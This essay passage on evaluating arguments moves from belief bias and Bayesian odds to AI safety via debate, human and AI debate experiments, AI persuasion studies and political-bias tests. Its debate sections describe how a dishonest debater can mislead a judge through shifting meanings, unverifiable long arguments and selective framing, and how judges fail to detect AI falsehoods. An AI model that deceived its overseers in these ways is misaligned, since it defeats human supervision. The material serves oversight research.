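Reading the premises first may also help. Lambell, Evans and Handley report in *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation task* that people in the 1983 experiments who mentioned the conclusion first were more likely to judge an argument by whether they believed its conclusion. Those who started with the premises reasoned better. Careful reasoners might just prefer to start there, but an evaluator loses little by covering the conclusion until she has judged the premises.

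### Mixed evidence

In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper studied something closer to a political argument. They recruited 48 students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it. Each student read about two studies the researchers had invented, one finding that executions deter murder and the other finding that they do not. The researchers varied which method went with which result, so the same method supported the death penalty for some readers and counted against it for others.

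Students on each side thought the study supporting their view was more convincing and better conducted. Psychologists call this biased assimilation. After reading the same mixed evidence, both groups also said their views had become stronger. Later work supports the finding of biased assimilation better than the finding that views became stronger. In 1993, Arthur Miller and colleagues again found biased ratings, but much less sign of polarisation when they measured attitudes directly instead of asking people how their views had changed.

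Some of this bias may be reasonable. If a woman who has weighed 70 kilograms for years steps on a scale and it shows 30, she should suspect the scale. An economist with strong evidence that public spending creates jobs has some reason to look for a mistake in a study that finds the opposite. The students may have thought they were doing the same. This does not justify the bias with the syllogisms, where the question was only whether the conclusion followed from the premises.

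Even when the suspicion is reasonable, it can later lead an evaluator to count her original opinion twice. Suppose she already thinks there is a 75% chance that the act lowered unemployment, or odds of 3 to 1. She reads a worthless argument that it did, and because the conclusion sounds right to her, she treats the argument as tripling the odds. She ends up at 9 to 1, or 90%, although she has learned nothing.

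### From arguments to belief

An argument triples the odds on a claim if we would be three times as likely to come across it if the claim were true as if it were false. Suppose that a comparison of states would favour the stimulus act 75% of the time if the act had lowered unemployment, and 25% of the time if it had not. A comparison that favours the act then triples the odds. Suppose also that the argument from benefits halves them and that the two are independent, meaning that once we know whether the act lowered unemployment, learning about one argument tells us nothing more about the other. Someone who starts with even odds should end with odds of

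1 × 3 × ½ = 1.5,

which is a probability of 1.5/2.5, or 60%.

A critique of an argument reduces that argument's effect, whereas an argument on the other side is evidence against the conclusion. On its own, the comparison of states raises the probability from 50% to 75%. Suppose someone publishes a critique of it that scores 0.25 for strength times centrality. Under Cooper's rubric, this removes a quarter of the increase and leaves about 69%, or odds of 2.2. The argument from benefits halves those odds to 1.1, so the final probability is about 52% instead of 60%. A critique that completely refuted the comparison would return the evaluator to 50% before she considered benefits, but no lower, because refuting the comparison gives her no reason to think that the act failed.

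The calculation needs a claim that is either true or false, so for the worth claim the evaluator would first have to choose a rule for weighing gains against losses. It also works better for evidence than for purely philosophical arguments. The argument about Aunt Dahlia contains no observations, and it is hard to say how likely we would be to find an argument that good if its conclusion were false. Any number we give for that likelihood is a rough guess about how often arguments of that quality mislead people.

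Shared premises weaken the combined effect of several arguments. Suppose two economists each use the same model to argue that the act lowered unemployment. The model has a 50% chance of being sound. If it is sound, both arguments are certain to point to the right answer, and if it is not, each is no better than a separate coin toss. A single argument of this kind still triples the odds, because it favours the act 75% of the time if the act worked and 25% of the time if it did not. If the arguments were independent, the two together would multiply the odds by nine. But the chance that both favour the act is

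0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 if the act worked, and

0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.125 if it did not.

Together, the two arguments multiply the odds by 0.625/0.125, or five. Starting from even odds and allowing for the argument from benefits, the probability is 71%. Wrongly treating the two arguments as independent would give 82%. If the second argument only repeated the first in different words, it would add nothing and the probability would still be 60%.

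Selective presentation can do even more damage. Suppose an advocate makes five independent comparisons of states, each of which would triple the odds if it favoured the act, and tells the evaluator about only one that did. If the act worked, the chance of finding at least one such comparison would be 1 − 0.25<sup>5</sup>, or 99.9%. If the act did not work, the chance would still be 1 − 0.75<sup>5</sup>, or 76%. The reported comparison therefore multiplies the odds by only about 1.3, and combined with the argument from benefits it gives a probability of 40% instead of 60%.

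This evaluator at least knows that there were five comparisons. An evaluator who sees only the favourable result, and thinks it is the only one, will triple the odds, and her arithmetic will be correct. If she then learned that the other four had gone against the act, she would have to divide the odds by three for each of them, leaving 1 to 27 before she considered benefits. An opponent of the act who knew about those four comparisons would have good reason to mention them.

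## Testing whether a method of judging can be trusted

Courts and legislatures rely on opponents to bring up what an advocate leaves out. To test whether this makes their decisions more accurate, we would need to know which decisions were correct, and for claims that cannot be settled, we don't. *Does this democracy work?* (Williams, 2025) describes the problem as circular, because we can know which decisions were correct only if we already know that the procedure behind them is reliable.

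Williams takes the idea from the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer. Early scientists could not trust a thermometer's reading unless they knew the thermometer was accurate, and they could not check its accuracy without already knowing the temperature they were trying to measure.

Scientists could have started with the procedure and defined temperature as whatever a certain thermometer showed. That thermometer could then never be wrong, so nobody would have had a reason to build a better one. Or they could have started with a known outcome, such as the temperature of boiling water. But water does not always boil at exactly the same temperature, and a thermometer that is right at the boiling point may be wrong at other temperatures.

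Scientists developed thermometers by using the readings and their beliefs about the instruments to correct each other. They began with how hot things felt, noticed that fluids expand as they get hotter, and built instruments that relied on this. With these instruments they found that the boiling point varied, so they switched to the temperature of steam, which varied less, and made better thermometers. Williams calls this approach coherentist because it judges success by how well the readings fit with beliefs about the instrument. Coherence alone is weak evidence, since two economists can hold opposite views of the stimulus that are each coherent. It was stronger evidence for thermometers because the readings could contradict what scientists expected.

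### Whether voters choose correctly

Epistemic democrats defend democracy partly on the ground that it tends to make correct decisions. Many of them rely on the Condorcet jury theorem. Suppose that n people (an odd number) vote on two options, one of which is correct, and that each votes independently and has probability p of being right. The chance that the majority is right is

Σ<sub>k > n/2</sub> [n! / (k!(n − k)!)] p<sup>k</sup>(1 − p)<sup>n − k</sup>,

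where k is the number of people who vote correctly. If p is above one half, this approaches certainty as the group grows:

| Chance that each voter is right | Majority of 101 voters | Majority of 10,001 voters |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 51% | 58% | 98% |
| 49% | 42% | 2% |

The last two rows are the problem, because if misleading campaigns make voters even slightly worse than a coin toss, a large electorate becomes almost certain to choose wrongly. We cannot tell from the theorem which row describes a real election, and we would need a list of correct decisions to measure how often voters are right.

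The usual response is to look at the conditions of the vote, such as whether people were honest, informed and independent. The philosophers Robert Goodin and Kai Spiekermann suggested that the 2016 Brexit referendum may have gone wrong because of campaign lies, including the misleading suggestion that Britain could spend its EU membership fee on the National Health Service. Williams replies that the lies may have had little effect, or may even have led mistaken voters to the correct choice. Leave won about 52% of the vote, so a lie that moved one voter in fifty could have decided the result, but we still would not know whether the result was wrong. Williams accepts that widely believed lies are a reason to trust a vote less. If a claim cannot be settled, an evaluator can rarely hope for more than reasons like this.

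David Estlund instead starts with outcomes. He argues that we can recognise some disasters, such as famine and genocide, without trusting any procedure, and that a democracy that avoids them probably judges other matters well too. Williams objects that people disagree about which wars and epidemics count as such disasters. Voters may also take unusual care to avoid famine, so their record on famine may be weak evidence of how well they judge a spending bill.

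Goodin and Estlund also tried a coherentist test. If 98% of voters agree, the theorem implies that the average voter is right either 98% or 2% of the time. Both seem implausible, so the voters were probably following one another. The economists' vote of 37 to one on the unemployment claim looks suspicious for the same reason, although the question set such a low bar that each economist might have had a 97% chance of being right.

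### Debate before a judge

Researchers who want people to be able to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves face the same circle. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a procedure that works like this:

1. Two AI systems see a question and each gives an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements.
3. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who gave the most true and useful information.
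4. Each system's training rewards it for winning.

The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. An argument about prime numbers shows why this might be true. Alice claims that there are nine primes up to 20, when there are eight. Bob asks her to split the total, and she says there are five up to 10 and four above it. Bob challenges the five, so she splits it into three primes up to 5 and two from 6 to 10. Bob challenges the two, so Alice has to name them, and she says 7 and 9. The judge only has to notice that 9 is 3 × 3. With a million numbers instead of 20, about 20 steps would be enough.

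Irving and colleagues prove a general version of this. If both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can do only fairly quick calculations can correctly answer any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

The unemployment claim is different because the argument does not end in a step the judge can check. Irving and colleagues note that two debaters cannot usefully argue over how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. Likewise, nobody can observe what the unemployment rate would have been without the act. A debate could still narrow the dispute to something checkable, such as whether two states had similar job losses before the act, but the judge would then have to decide how much the answer mattered.

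Most of the evidence about the stimulus is also made up of many weak pieces, whereas a debate follows one line of argument. Irving and colleagues suggest that a debater could state how strong each piece is and let the opponent attack any overstatement, but they admit that people often find such arguments hard to judge.

They also want the judge to reward a debater who admits ignorance and shows that it is justified. "Nobody knows" may well be the best answer to whether the act lowered unemployment by more than one point. But if that answer always won, debates would be useless. Developers could tell if their systems pleaded ignorance too often, but they might miss cases where a system should have admitted ignorance and its opponent failed to point this out.

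### Ambiguous words and arguments too long to check

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI tried debate with people in both roles, using short but tricky physics problems. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, report that dishonest debaters often escaped by changing what their words meant. Someone arguing about the stimulus could do the same:

1. The act lowered unemployment.
2. If the act lowered unemployment, Congress was right to choose it over tax cuts.
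3. So Congress was right to choose it over tax cuts.

If an opponent attacks the first line, the debater says she meant "compared with doing nothing." If the opponent attacks the second, she says she meant "compared with tax cuts." To prevent this, the researchers let the opponent cross-examine a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. The copy does not know which meaning will help later, so the debater has to stick to one meaning or contradict herself in front of the judge.

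Under later rules for debate, the judge decides which of two answers is better, because whether a claim is "true" can be ambiguous. For the shopper whose prices rose on one basket and fell on the other, a judge who had to mark "prices rose" as true or false would have to pick a basket. A judge comparing answers can instead prefer "it depends on the basket" to a plain yes. The judge still needs a standard for "better", and an ambiguous standard causes the same problem. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) points out that an AI judge applying ambiguous criteria has to choose one interpretation of them. For the worth claim, it might decide how to weigh jobs against debt without telling anyone.

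Long arguments are harder to judge. Mathematicians know that RSA-2048, a 617-digit number, is the product of two primes, but nobody has published them. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that the number is prime because it has no prime factor up to some number X and none between X and its square root. One of these two claims must be false, because the smaller prime is below the square root. If the debater chooses X cleverly, each claim is equally likely to be the false one, and the honest debater cannot tell which it is without finding the factor.

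The dishonest debater can keep dividing each claim the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims and only one is false, so a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of finding the flaw. Siding against long arguments would not help, because many true conclusions also need long arguments in which nobody can vouch for every step.

Economists argue about the stimulus using models with many equations and assumptions. A critic may have good reason to think a model's answer is wrong but be unable to find the mistake. The motivating example in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), a paper about designing better rules for debate, is an AI agent that completes a research project in quantitative social science. The paper uses this example because even an expert would find the whole project very hard to judge directly.

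### Experiments with known answers

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on claims about COVID-19. Two copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, argued for three rounds over whether a claim was true, and a human judge could question both of them. In a second procedure, called consultancy, the judge talked to a single copy that argued for a side chosen at random. About half the judges held mainstream views about COVID-19. The others were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks did not work. Each procedure produced 448 sessions, and the table shows how often the judges were right:

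| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Overall, final answers were about 10 percentage points more accurate after debate than after consultancy. Among the sceptics the gap was 4.7 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.2). The selection of judges may also explain part of the difference. For the debates, the researchers chose 51 of the 68 people who had judged consultancies, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully. These judges were only slightly more accurate before the debates began, but they may have read the arguments more carefully.

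The 121 claims were controversial, but they could be settled. Each had to contain facts that someone could check in reliable sources, and the researchers removed vague claims. The claim that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks passed. A claim that the benefits of school closures outweighed their drawbacks would have failed.

Newer experiments have the same limit. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people to judge claims about ten little-known developments in science and technology. About half of the judges in each condition started with a false belief about the general topic. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy did not improve it. When the researchers combined several people's verdicts, giving more weight to confident ones, accuracy rose from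 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it.

AI judges gained much less, and increasing their panels from three to seven did not make them significantly more accurate. The jury theorem does not predict an improvement here, because the researchers had given about half of the AI judges false beliefs, which left a typical judge right only about half the time, and because many panels consisted of copies of one model. When three copies discussed a claim, a judge in the minority abandoned a correct answer more often than a wrong one (25.8% against 17.7%).

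In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the judge had to decide whether an answer to a mathematics problem was correct. No experiment from 2026 appears to have tested debate on claims that cannot be settled, and it is hard to see how such an experiment could measure the judges' accuracy.

*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports debates between models on 145 subjective questions, including moral dilemmas. Accuracy could not be calculated without an answer key, so the experiment recorded which side won. Models were more persuasive when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand, but another model rated their arguments against that position as better, particularly for clarity and relevance. If the winning side can differ from the side with the better-rated arguments, winning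 and rated quality cannot both be good substitutes for an answer key.

### Winning the judge over

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured persuasion in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first experiment, participants rated a British policy from 0 to 100, talked with a persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who helped choose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. They moved people 8.3 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and the AI systems moved people 4.6 points more than that. In another experiment, AI raised more than three times as much extra money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

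AI seems to be more persuasive mainly because it can supply more information in the same time. When the researchers limited an AI to messages about as long and as slow as a person's, its advantage over the best human debaters disappeared. Across 13 groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation explained 89% of the variation in how far people moved, while the number of accurate claims explained only 75%. People also could not tell when they were hearing false claims. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

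The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people whom the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But a judge usually gives a verdict right after hearing the arguments, when the effect is strongest.

A win is evidence of truth only to the extent that true claims win more often than false ones. Rahman and colleagues' percentages imply that judges ended up agreeing with the single AI consultant in 84% of the sessions in which it was right and 63% of those in which it was wrong. Learning that it had won would multiply the odds on its claim by 0.84/0.63, or about 1.3, which raises a probability of 50% to 57%. A win in a debate was better evidence, multiplying the odds by about 2.3, because the correct side won about 70% of the time and the wrong side 30%.

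Hackenburg and colleagues' persuaders had no opponent, so their results are a better guide to consultancy than to debate. An opponent can expose a false claim, but may struggle against a misleading selection of true ones. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) warns that a debater can influence a judge by how it frames truthful evidence. In a debate about the stimulus, nobody can work out how strongly a win supports the winning side, because nobody knows how often the right side wins arguments about what would have happened otherwise.

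### Checks that need no answer key

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a way to test thermometers without knowing any true temperatures. He compared instruments of the same type and found that mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed, so they could not all be right. Evaluators can test a judge in a similar way by changing something that should not affect the verdict.

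One such change is to switch which political side an argument supports. For example, one version of a study comparing states might conclude that the stimulus lowered unemployment, while a second version, with the same method, sample size and weaknesses, concludes that the stimulus raised it. A judge should give both the same score for how well the evidence supports the conclusion. Lord, Ross and Lepper used this design in their study of views on the death penalty, and the students they tested failed. The two versions must match closely, because a judge who prefers a careful study to a sloppy one is not showing bias. The test also works better for ratings of arguments than for beliefs about the conclusions, because a judge with other evidence about the stimulus can reasonably find one conclusion more plausible.

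Evaluators can also judge an argument without knowing who made it. In 2003 the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen reported that students judged a welfare policy mainly by which party they thought supported it, even when the policy went against their usual views. Hiding the source prevents this but also removes useful information, because an economist with a good forecasting record deserves more trust than a stranger. Evaluators can rate the argument first, then consider who made it when deciding what to believe.

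The simplest check is to ask the same question again and see whether the answer changes. Before their debates in 2025, Carro and colleagues put 300 subjective questions to four AI models five times each, then reworded them. They discarded 155 of the questions because at least one model was inconsistent when the wording changed. They also found that the judge tended to favour the second debater if that debater could read the first one's argument before replying. Repeating a question word for word would not have revealed this bias, because a judge with a constant bias gives the same answer every time.

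AI developers have published tests of political even-handedness that work similarly. In October 2025, OpenAI described a test with about 500 questions on 100 topics, worded from liberal, neutral and conservative points of view. OpenAI checked whether the model gave political opinions as its own, covered only one side, or became more heated in response to heated questions. It estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in actual use showed signs of political bias.

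Anthropic published a test the following month with 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as requests to argue for one party's health policy and then for the other's. The main grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, compared the two responses for depth, quality of evidence and willingness to help. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Because the main grader was judging its own responses, Williams's circle applies here too. Anthropic also tried other models as graders, including one from OpenAI, and got broadly similar results. That makes simple favouritism less likely, but the graders could share a mistaken standard of equal treatment.

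A method can treat both sides equally and still be inaccurate. A model that writes equally persuasive essays for and against the stimulus has treated both sides alike, but at most one of the essays reaches the right conclusion about unemployment. A judge who gives every political claim a probability of 50% also passes the swapping test, even though some of those claims have known answers. If one party says that unemployment averaged 9.6% over 2010 and the other says it averaged 15%, it is a mistake to treat the two claims as equally likely. When the evidence favours one side, an accurate judge will agree with that side more often, and someone who counts verdicts by party may mistake this for bias.

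A judge can also pass all these checks while following a bad rule, such as always siding with whoever makes more factual claims, as many of Hackenburg and colleagues' participants in effect did. Swapping the political sides, hiding the names and asking again would not change this judge's verdicts. An evaluator could instead plant errors in an argument, for example by changing the 9.6% to 6.9% or counting one state twice, and see whether the judge's rating falls. The evaluator knows these are errors even when nobody can settle the main claim. A judge who catches them is at least checking the facts, but might still miss a mistake that nobody knew how to plant, such as the careful economist's underestimate of the spillovers between states.
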